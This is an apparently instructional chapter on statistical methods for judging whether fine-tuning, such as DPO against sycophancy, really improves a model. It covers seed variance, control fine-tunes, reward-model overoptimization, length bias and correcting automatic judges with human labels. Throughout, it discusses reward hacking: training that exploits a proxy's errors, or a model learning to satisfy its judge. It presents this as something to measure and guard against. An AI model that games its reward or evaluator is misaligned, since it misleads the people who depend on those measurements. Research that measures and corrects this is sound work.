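Some studies, such as *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, report the uncertainty from training seeds and from test items separately. To claim that a recipe works on prompts like those tested, the developer needs one interval that includes both.

The calculation starts by sorting the errors into those that differ between runs and those that all runs share. The variance of the five gains is 4.0², or 16 squared points. Each tuned model gave one reply per prompt, so this figure includes the tuned model's reply noise, which the null test put at 8. The remaining 8 is run noise, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The earlier analysis also found 8.2 for the variation between prompts and 8 for the baseline's reply noise. Those two are common to all five comparisons and add up to 16.2. With R runs, the formula is:

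variance of the average gain = (run noise + tuned model's reply noise)/R + prompt noise + baseline's reply noise

For five runs, the variance is (8 + 8)/5 + 8.2 + 8 = 3.2 + 16.2 = 19.4, so the standard error is 4.4 points.

The multiplier has to reflect the fact that the two parts rest on different amounts of data. The 3.2 comes from five runs and has 4 degrees of freedom, while the 16.2 comes from 120 prompts and has about 119. A standard approximation, named after Welch and Satterthwaite, combines them:

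degrees of freedom ≈ (3.2 + 16.2)² / (3.2²/4 + 16.2²/119) ≈ 79

With 79 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 1.99 and the interval is 0.2 to 17.8 points. The table shows how the result depends on the design, assuming the five runs still average 9 points.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval for the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one reply per prompt | 5.7 | −1.1 to 21.1 |
| Five runs, one reply per prompt | 4.4 | 0.2 to 17.8 |
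| Five runs, ten replies per prompt from the baseline only | 3.5 | 2.0 to 16.0 |
| Five runs, ten replies per prompt from every model | 3.3 | 2.5 to 15.5 |

Adding more runs alone would not help much beyond this point, because even an unlimited number would leave the shared variance of 16.2, which gives a standard error of 4.0. Collecting repeated replies from the baseline is efficient because all five comparisons use them. The third design takes 1,800 replies in total, while the fourth takes 7,200 and is only slightly more precise. New prompts would help even more, if the developer can write them. One reply from every model to each of 480 prompts would take 2,880 replies and give a standard error of about 2.5 points.

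The estimate of run noise is the least reliable number in this calculation. Even with no run noise, the randomness of the replies would make the gains of five models at least this spread out about 9% of the time. The true run noise could also be much larger than 8. If different runs do well on different prompts, the formula counts that variation as both run noise and prompt noise, which makes it slightly conservative.

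All five runs also used the same preference data, so the interval describes what this recipe does with this data set. To make a claim about newly collected preferences, a developer would need to collect some and train on them.

### What a single run can support

Many developers can afford only one full training run. They can still use the original interval of 0.4 to 19.6 points for the claim that this tuned model gives in less often than the baseline on prompts like these. Run noise doesn't affect that claim, because all the model's users will get the same weights. But the interval is valid only if the developer did not pick this run as the best of several on the same prompts.

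The developer should not also claim that DPO with this data makes models less sycophantic, or that it works better than another recipe. The best substitute for the missing estimate of run noise is a figure from earlier training runs with a similar model, method and metric. If the developer knew that the run noise was 8 squared points, the interval for the recipe would be −1.1 to 21.1, as shown in the table. If that figure came from only five earlier runs, the interval would widen to about −2 to 22.

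When no such figure exists, the developer can calculate how much variation between runs would change the conclusion. The original standard error was 4.9 points, and the interval for a 10-point gain includes zero once the standard error exceeds 5.1. A standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs would raise it that far. Liu and colleagues found 1.2 to 2.3 points for supervised training followed by DPO, on a different behaviour, so this developer has little basis for a claim about the recipe. If a single run had produced a 30-point gain with the same standard error, the standard deviation between runs would have to be more than 14 points to change the conclusion. That is well above anything in these studies apart from the extreme upper limit for the Greek model.

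### Finding out which ingredient worked

A gain that appears with every seed may still not come from the part of the training that the developer credits. Any further training changes a model somewhat, through the style of the new text or practice with the format. A control fine-tune repeats the training without the credited part. Kaplan's comparison model, tuned only on correct medical advice, was one example. In the running example, the developer could train on the same pairs but choose at random which reply in each pair to label as preferred. If this control also gave in less often than the baseline, that much of the gain would not come from the preferences.

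The Greek study used a control to test how it selected training data. The researchers had rated examples for how well they showed a chain of reasoning, and had trained a model on the 15,607 highest-rated. They predicted that this model would beat one trained on the same number of randomly drawn examples by more than 2 points. It scored 69.5, and the model trained on random examples scored 69.0.

They used a more unusual control, random rewards, in a later experiment. They trained their released Greek model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that were correct, complete and in the requested format. They trained a second copy for the same number of steps on the same prompts, but with rewards drawn at random. They included this control because earlier work had found that random rewards could produce most of the benefit of such training in this family of models, presumably by bringing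 out abilities the models already had. Before training, they committed to withdrawing any claim about a measure on which the random-reward model did as well as the model trained with real rewards.

| | Before | Random reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers not in the requested format | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

They claim the improvement in format but not the one in accuracy, because 3.5 points is well within the 7.7-point range of their three seeds. Each condition had only one run. The format measure had ranged from 3% to 41% between seeds in the earlier experiment, but there each seed was a complete fine-tune from the original model, whereas here every copy started from the same checkpoint. Two other copies, trained with extra rewards for the language of their reasoning, finished at 5.6% and 2.8%. All the copies shared one seed, so they are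 not independent repetitions, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The evidence is weaker for another result. After the researchers rewarded the model for obeying an instruction to reason in English, its obedience rate rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, while the random-reward copy stayed at 44.1%. But a copy with no reward for obedience reached 48.8%, only about 5 points lower, and this comparison rests on a single run of each. The researchers acknowledge that the result fell short of the target they had set in advance.

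Cho and colleagues used controls to test two other explanations for GAPO's advantage. GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO, so they gave SimPO a second pass through the data. Its win rate rose from 32.1 to 33.0, still below GAPO's 35.7. They also replaced GAPO's test of each pair with a simpler measure, the size of the update the pair would cause, and got a win rate of 33.5. These were single runs, and SimPO's standard deviation between seeds was 1.4 points, so we can't tell whether the simpler version is better than SimPO. The 2.2-point gap between it and GAPO is only suggestive evidence that GAPO is better.

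Unlike the original baseline, a control fine-tune has its own run noise. In the running example, if both kinds of training were equally variable, the difference between one tuned model and one control would have a run-noise variance of 16 instead of 8. A developer who wants to attribute a gain to the preferences therefore needs several runs of both the control and the real fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result when they tested whether the preferred replies could have produced the gain from DPO without the rejected ones. They trained the same starting model to imitate only the preferred replies. This raised the gist score by 0.3 points and the detail score by 0.9, while DPO raised them by 8.0 and 6.8. The control seems to have been a single run, but the gain from DPO varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so differences of 6 to 8 points are unlikely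 to be chance.

The five seeds and the control can't rule out a problem with the scores themselves. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rewards for choosing the preference pairs and scored the final evaluation, so DPO could have taught the model to satisfy that particular judge. Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on new texts, using a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, for questions with no single correct wording. After four rounds of DPO, the score for recovering the intent of a harmful request rose from 64 to 77. But on summaries of medical notes, where a fixed rule checked the answers, the share of patients' ages recovered to within two years fell from 49% to 27%.

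## Experiments with a known true reward

A developer usually can't tell how much of the gain is real when one model supplies both the rewards and the final scores, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Paying people to score every reply at every stage of training costs too much, so researchers instead run experiments in which they choose the true reward themselves.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model replaces the human raters. It scores pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair counts as preferred. A smaller reward model is trained on these preferences. The researchers then optimize a language model against the smaller model's score (the proxy reward) and track the larger model's score (the gold reward) on the language model's replies.

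Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized the language model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Both methods led to reward overoptimization, meaning that the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

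### The distance from the starting model

To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each model had moved from its starting point. To calculate it, one divides each reply's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over replies the tuned model writes. The KL divergence is zero if training changed nothing, and it would be 2 if every reply the tuned model wrote had become 7.4 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model, but it changes which replies come out, so it also has a KL divergence, conventionally taken as log n − (n − 1)/n.

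With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the rise in gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization slows and then reverses that rise. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. More preference data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

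Overoptimization also affects DPO, the method in the running example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

### Why selection inflates the score

A reward model can overstate improvement without being badly flawed. Suppose each reply's proxy score is its gold score plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. The standard deviation of the proxy score is then √2 = 1.41 gold standard deviations. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 replies gains an average of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 gold standard deviations on the proxy.

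Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score. The selected reply is really 1.25 gold standard deviations better than an average one, and the other 1.25 is error. For errors of any size, the formula is:

gold gain = proxy gain × gold variance / (gold variance + error variance)

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
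|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

As with a biased judge, more test prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Suppose a developer uses the proxy to score one ordinary reply and one best-of-16 reply to each of 120 prompts. The difference between the two scores has a variance of about 2.6, with 2.0 from the ordinary reply and 0.6 from the best-of-16 reply. The 95% interval for the mean difference is 2.2 to 2.8 with 120 prompts and 2.47 to 2.53 with 12,000.

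The same inflation occurs whenever the score used to measure a result also helped to choose it. For example, a developer might use a judge to pick the preferred replies for DPO, or to decide which checkpoint to keep, and then report the same judge's score for the resulting model.

In this simple model, half of every proxy gain is real, so the gold reward never falls. The decline must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it stops helping.

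### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gold gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

The formula comes from treating the choice of a reply as a choice among random draws from a normal distribution, which puts two limits on the gain. A model that may move only a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with perfect information about the replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so the gain also can't exceed what the best of those 2M would give. The smaller limit applies, so once K passes roughly log M,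 the data can't guide further optimization, which mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them to make 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold gain it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

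In its simplest form, the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. There is strong evidence for such sharply diminishing returns, which persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and the square root fit significantly better only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fits also don't show when K becomes too large for a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the proxies. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

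### Errors on the replies that training favours

A reward model can be accurate on the starting model's replies and still become inaccurate as training changes that model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's replies might not prevent this. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will fit them best on replies like those in its training data, and the language model writes fewer such replies as it changes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

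Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights, which requires no new labels. For each reply in a comparison, they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the starting model, then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight. If both replies have become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times.

On a summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference 62.9% of the time, and those from the corrected method beat it 73.6% of the time. These are averages over three seeds, each with its own starting model and preference data. The reported standard deviations give an interval of roughly 5 to 16 points for the difference, so the method as a whole very probably helps.

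It is less clear that the new weights are the reason. The weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues shrank the differences by raising each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The method also lets the language model move further from the original, because it measures the KL penalty from the latest model instead. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three. Results can vary a lot between seeds, so the extra 1 to 4 points are weak evidence that the weights helped.

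The reward model's errors also matter more among the best replies than among the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential function of its score. By the paper's formula, training with a perfect reward model to a KL divergence of 1.3 would give the tuned model a 90% win rate against the starting model. Exactly reversing the reward model's ranking within the worse half of the replies would lower the win rate only to 89.8%, while doing so within the better half would lower it to 60%.

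Real scorers may be weakest in just that region. Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks each reply against. Their initial rubrics agreed with the gold judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the second figure isn't worse than guessing. But when a great reply ties with a good one, the model being trained gets no signal to prefer the great one. Models trained on these rubrics improved early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics by comparing several strong replies delayed the decline.

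A developer who validates a judge only on the baseline's replies could easily miss this problem. The judge's accuracy on the tuned model's best replies matters more, and those replies don't exist until after training.

### Scoring with a held-out reward model

One practical check is to score both models' replies with a second reward model, trained on different preference data and not used in the fine-tuning. If its errors are unrelated to the proxy's, selection can't have favoured them, and they average out. In the best-of-16 example, the measured gain would then be the correct 1.25. If its errors are as large as the proxy's and have correlation ρ with them, the measured gain would be 1.25 × (1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.5, that is 1.88, and half of the overstatement remains.

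Some correlation is likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found substantial correlations, which were higher among more accurate models. The best available held-out model may therefore have many of the same faults.

The design effect for clustered prompts also applies to correlated scorers. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another, held-out reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an identical error in all four scorers.

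Averaging the scores of several reward models helped somewhat in a test with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for single reward models, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

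Agreement among scorers is poor evidence that they are right. If every scorer overrates a confident tone by the same amount, the scores will look the same as if confident replies were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Held-out scorers can also disagree with each other. Two from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer should therefore choose the held-out model before seeing its results, or report results from several.

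Benchmark accuracy is of limited use for choosing a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. Language models trained against them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the one trained against the least accurate reward model scored highest.

### Plotting the gain against KL divergence

A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether training stopped before or after the peak. A developer who saved checkpoints can run each one on the same prompts and plot its proxy gain and held-out gain against the square root of its KL divergence from the baseline. Estimating that divergence requires only the probabilities that the checkpoint and the baseline assign to the checkpoint's own replies. If the proxy gain keeps rising while the held-out gain levels off or falls, the later training is probably exploiting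 the proxy's errors.

With only 120 prompts, a drop of a few points between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest held-out gain is also a form of selection, so the developer should measure its final gain on fresh prompts.

The plot is useful for comparing checkpoints from one training method, but not for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, and then peaked at a higher gold reward. KL divergence can also grow through changes that affect neither reward. Penalising it may offer no special protection, since in their experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

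### Comparing replies of equal length

Length is the best-known feature that reward models reward for its own sake, but there are others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. A developer can run the same counts on the baseline's and the tuned model's replies in a few minutes. If the counts barely differ, these features are unlikely to explain the gain.

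If the tuned model's replies are longer, the extra length may not have raised their scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared incorrect answers of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 words, and then with padded versions of the correct answers that averaged 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often. The reward models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

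The developer can test a scorer the same way, by lengthening the baseline's replies without changing their content and scoring them again. This shows how much of the gain length alone could produce. Another test uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such pairs from human votes, keeping those in which the rejected reply was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. A scorer that usually picks the longer reply in these pairs is a poor choice for evaluating a model that has become wordier.

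Comparing only replies of similar length is simpler, but it can remove part of a real improvement. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A model that learns to hold firm may write longer replies because disagreeing politely takes more words. The developer should report the gain both with and without matching for length. Length doesn't explain a gain that remains after matching, but if the gain disappears, the cause is uncertain.

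Penalizing length during training has its own risks. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning with penalties of different strengths, using four seeds for each. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither measure. This is probably because cutting words also cut expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to give lower scores to anyway.

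Corrections to the reward model can fail in a similar way. One published method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of replies. But when Lamparth and colleagues looked only at replies to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation among replies to the same prompt is the one to check, because training and best-of-n sampling choose between such replies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the tuned model's changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together, since correcting one may shift another.

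### The gold reward is also a model

In these experiments, the "truth" is usually another model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Wen and colleagues found that human raters sometimes approve replies that only look right, and a gold model trained on such ratings would give those replies high scores.

The substitution may also make the proxies look better than they would in practice. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models had the same architecture, and they acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. In the rubric experiments, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the gold judge. This helps isolate the effect of better rubrics, but the judge would count any preference peculiar to GPT-4.1 as quality. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with medical and financial benchmarks based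 on experts' criteria. Scores on these benchmarks also rose and then fell during long training.

In experiments with several gold models and training methods, the proxy reward has kept rising after the gold reward levelled off or started to fall. But the values of α and β from one experiment don't transfer to another developer's reward model, so the developer can't use them to correct a reported gain. To estimate how much a particular judge overstates the improvement, the developer needs people to label a random sample of replies from both the baseline and the tuned model.

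## Checking automatic judges against human labels

To combine a judge's scores with a random sample of human labels, one first has to know how the judge's errors affect the gain.

Suppose a model gives in on a share θ of the prompts. The judge catches a share s of those replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share f of the others (its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity). On average it will report this rate:

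reported rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ) = f + (s − f) × θ

If s and f are the same for both models, the leading f disappears when the developer subtracts one rate from the other:

reported gain = (s − f) × true gain

The factor s − f equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. On this measure, one of Fiedler's judges scored 0.38 for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for another's. A judge that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones has a factor of 0.85, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. If a judge's error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, they can make a real gain look smaller but can't create a false one.

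Now suppose the fine-tuning changes how the model gives in without changing how often. Both models give in on 40% of prompts, but the judge catches 90% of the baseline's bad replies and only 75% of the tuned model's. With 5% false alarms on both, the reported rates are:

baseline: 0.90 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 39%

tuned model: 0.75 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 33%

The developer sees a gain of 6 points where none exists. With the subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the tuned model, the general formula is:

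reported gain = (s₁ − f₁) × true gain + (s₀ − s₁) × θ₀ + (f₀ − f₁) × (1 − θ₀)

If the behaviour is rare, the last term matters most. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts both before and after training. If the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls by about 2 points, roughly as much as if training had eliminated the behaviour.

### Do a judge's biases cancel?

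A judge's errors make a real gain look smaller even if its error rates stay the same, so Kaplan's argument that constant biases cancel is only partly right. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice labelled 77% of known harmful answers as harmful and none of the correct ones. If those rates held for the fine-tuned models, a reported rate of 54% harmful answers would mean a true rate of about 70%. Kaplan does warn that the reported rates are too low.

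The null test, which Kaplan also cites as direct evidence, can't show whether fine-tuning changed the judge's accuracy, because it compares a model with itself. Kaplan's checks against labels are more relevant. On 60 replies from the tests, the classifier agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time where the reply took a clear position, and on a separate set of harmful requests it agreed on 71 of 72. But those figures pool replies from many models, with too few from each to compare their error rates. The 77% figure comes from the published data set that supplied the training answers, not from replies the fine-tuned models wrote. These limitations don't undermine the falls of 30 and 43 points, because the classifier's accuracy would have had to collapse to produce them. The results near zero are less secure, because a change of a few points in the error rates could hide a small shift or create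 the appearance of one.

Testing whether a judge's errors are constant takes a lot of labels. If people labelled each model's replies to 40 prompts, about 16 replies per model would be bad. If the judge caught 90% of one model's bad replies and 75% of the other's, the interval for that 15-point difference would run from about −11 to 41 points. To detect such a difference 80% of the time, the developer would need about 97 bad replies from each model, or about 240 labelled replies from each.

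An inconclusive check like this gives little protection. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, the judge's scores for the two models were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference just included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but according to the judge's verdicts it was 4.6 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but according to the verdicts it was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting for the judge's errors in every case is safer than correcting only after a test has found a problem.

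### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often justify a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By a widely used convention, values above 0.6 count as "substantial" and values above 0.8 as "almost perfect".

Arawjo simulated studies that rely on such a figure and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but tests using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

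The likely reason is that agreement depends mainly on the judge's random errors, while false positives come from a consistent preference for one model. Suppose people's ratings vary across replies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Fine-tuning changes the rating on individual prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average change is zero. The judge overrates the tuned model by 0.2 points relative to the baseline and also makes random errors. This is what happens on 120 prompts:

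| Standard deviation of the judge's random errors | Correlation with human ratings | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 0.78 | 43% |
| 0.3 points | 0.95 | 92% |

Reducing the random errors makes the judge agree better with people and makes the test sensitive enough to detect the 0.2-point preference. The preference hardly affects the correlation, which would be 0.96 instead of 0.95 without it.

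Arawjo's rates depend on the biases built into the simulation, so 37% is not a forecast for any particular judge. When the simulated judge had no preference for either condition, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. Developers can't tell from a measure of agreement whether their own judge prefers one condition.

Arawjo used real essays to show how this can mislead careful researchers. Arawjo took 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics for which trained raters had given nearly equal scores (P = 0.47 for a difference). Six language models from six providers scored each essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, kappa was 0.66. But the averaged scores had a "highly significant" difference between topics (P = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had overrated one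 topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

Using the 30 human scores per topic to correct the analysis raised the P value to 0.31. Most of that change came from greater uncertainty in the estimates, since the largest estimated difference barely shrank. A single large P value from so few labels would be weak evidence that the topics were equal. Arawjo therefore repeated the correction with 300 random choices of which essays to label. The difference was significant in 5.0% of the repeats, about the rate expected if no difference existed. Arawjo picked this example to make the point, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

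A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In an artificial example, Arawjo added style rules to an AI tool that gives users feedback on practice job interviews. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25, but the rules also made the feedback shorter. The judge gave longer feedback higher scores, and its estimate of the change on 60 items was −0.08 points, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98. Its agreement with human scores was 0.83. Correcting the estimate with 15 labelled items raised it to 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

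### Correcting the gain with a random sample of labels

Arawjo's corrections use prediction-powered inference, which treats the judge's scores as predictions of what people would say and uses a random sample of human labels to measure how far off the predictions are. The method does not require knowing why the judge errs.

In the running example, suppose an automatic judge produced the verdicts in the two-by-two table, which shows a gain of 10 points on the 120 prompts. The developer picks 40 of those prompts at random. Two people read both models' replies to each prompt, without knowing which model wrote which reply, and the developer averages their verdicts. On these 40 prompts, the human scores show a gain of 7.5 points and the judge's scores show a gain of 12.5.

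The simplest version of the method subtracts the judge's error on the labelled prompts from its result for all the prompts. That error is 12.5 − 7.5 = 5 points, so the corrected gain is 10 − 5 = 5 points.

A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight on the judge's scores:

corrected gain = human gain on the 40 + weight × (judge's gain on all 120 − judge's gain on the 40)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Because the 40 prompts are a random sample, on average the judge's gain on them equals its gain on all 120, so the bracket averages zero. The judge's biases therefore don't bias the estimate, whatever the weight, even if they differ between the two models.

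The best weight minimises the estimate's variance. It equals the correlation between the human and judge changes, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human changes and divided by that of the judge changes. Here the squared correlation, ρ², is 0.4, so the correlation is 0.63, and the standard deviations are 0.55 for the human changes and 0.54 for the judge changes. The weight is therefore about 0.6, and the corrected gain is 7.5 + 0.6 × (10 − 12.5) = 6.0 points.

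With n labelled prompts out of N, the best weight reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a factor of 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N). The labels are then worth more than their number by this multiple, which Arawjo calls the label efficiency:

label efficiency = 1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

For the developer this is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 2/3) = 1.36, so the 40 labelled prompts are equivalent to about 55. The standard error is 0.55 / √55, or 7.4 points.

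| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 120 prompts | 10.0 | 0.4 to 19.6 |
| Human labels alone, 40 prompts | 7.5 | −9.5 to 24.5 |
| Both, weight of 1 | 5.0 | −10.4 to 20.4 |
| Both, weight of 0.6 | 6.0 | −8.6 to 20.6 |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it describes only the gain in the judge's verdicts. The developer has no good evidence about whether people would find a gain.

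Judging more prompts would help only a little, because the efficiency can't exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²), or 1.67 here, however many are judged. At most, the 40 labelled prompts would be as informative as 67 without the judge. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, the developer would need about 157 labelled prompts out of 1,000, compared with about 237 if people did all the scoring.

For a paired gain, the relevant correlation is between the changes in the judge's scores and the changes in the human scores. It can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. The noisier judge in the table of false-positive rates had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of single replies, but its correlation with the human changes would be only 0.40, so ρ² would be 0.16. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's removes much of the real variation between prompts but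 doubles the variance of the judge's random errors. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

### When the correction fails

With very few labels, the correction becomes unreliable. Arawjo cites Eyre and Madras's finding that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than an analysis of the labels alone, partly because the weight must be estimated from the same labels. Arawjo's software shrinks the weight to limit this problem and does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 labels. The recommended minimum is 30 per model.

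Perfect agreement in a small sample can hide a judge's errors. If the judge matches people on all 15 labelled items, the method treats it as perfect, although a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would match on all 15 about one time in five. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each model, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

The labels also have to come from a random sample of all the replies. In the example where both models give in on 40% of prompts, the judge flagged 39% of the baseline's replies and 33% of the tuned model's. If people checked only those replies, they would remove the false alarms and lower the rates to 36% and 30%. The false 6-point gain would remain, because it comes from bad replies that the judge didn't flag. Skipping long or ambiguous replies would cause a similar problem if the judge's misses on the tuned model are mostly among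 those replies.

For a paired comparison, people must label both models' replies to each chosen prompt. The developer also can't use those labels to improve the judge. If the developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the labels on the 40 prompts, its errors there will be smaller than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

Finally, the corrected gain is only as accurate as the human labels. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make people more likely to approve wrong answers, and correcting towards those people's verdicts would not reveal their mistakes. Raters should be harder to mislead about whether a model abandoned its correct answer if they are given the right answer and enough time to read the whole reply.

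### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older approach estimates the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from labelled replies, then solves the formula for the reported rate to find the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction, with an interval that allows for error in both the labelled sample and the test. The correction's main advantage appears when the labelled replies come from a different source with a different share of bad replies. Suppose 40% of the labelled replies and 20% of the test replies are bad, and in both sets the judge flags 90% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 39% of the labelled set, 1 point too low, and 22% of the test set, 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 would add 1 point to the test result, giving 23%.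 The older formula gives the true share, (22 − 5) / 0.85 = 20%.

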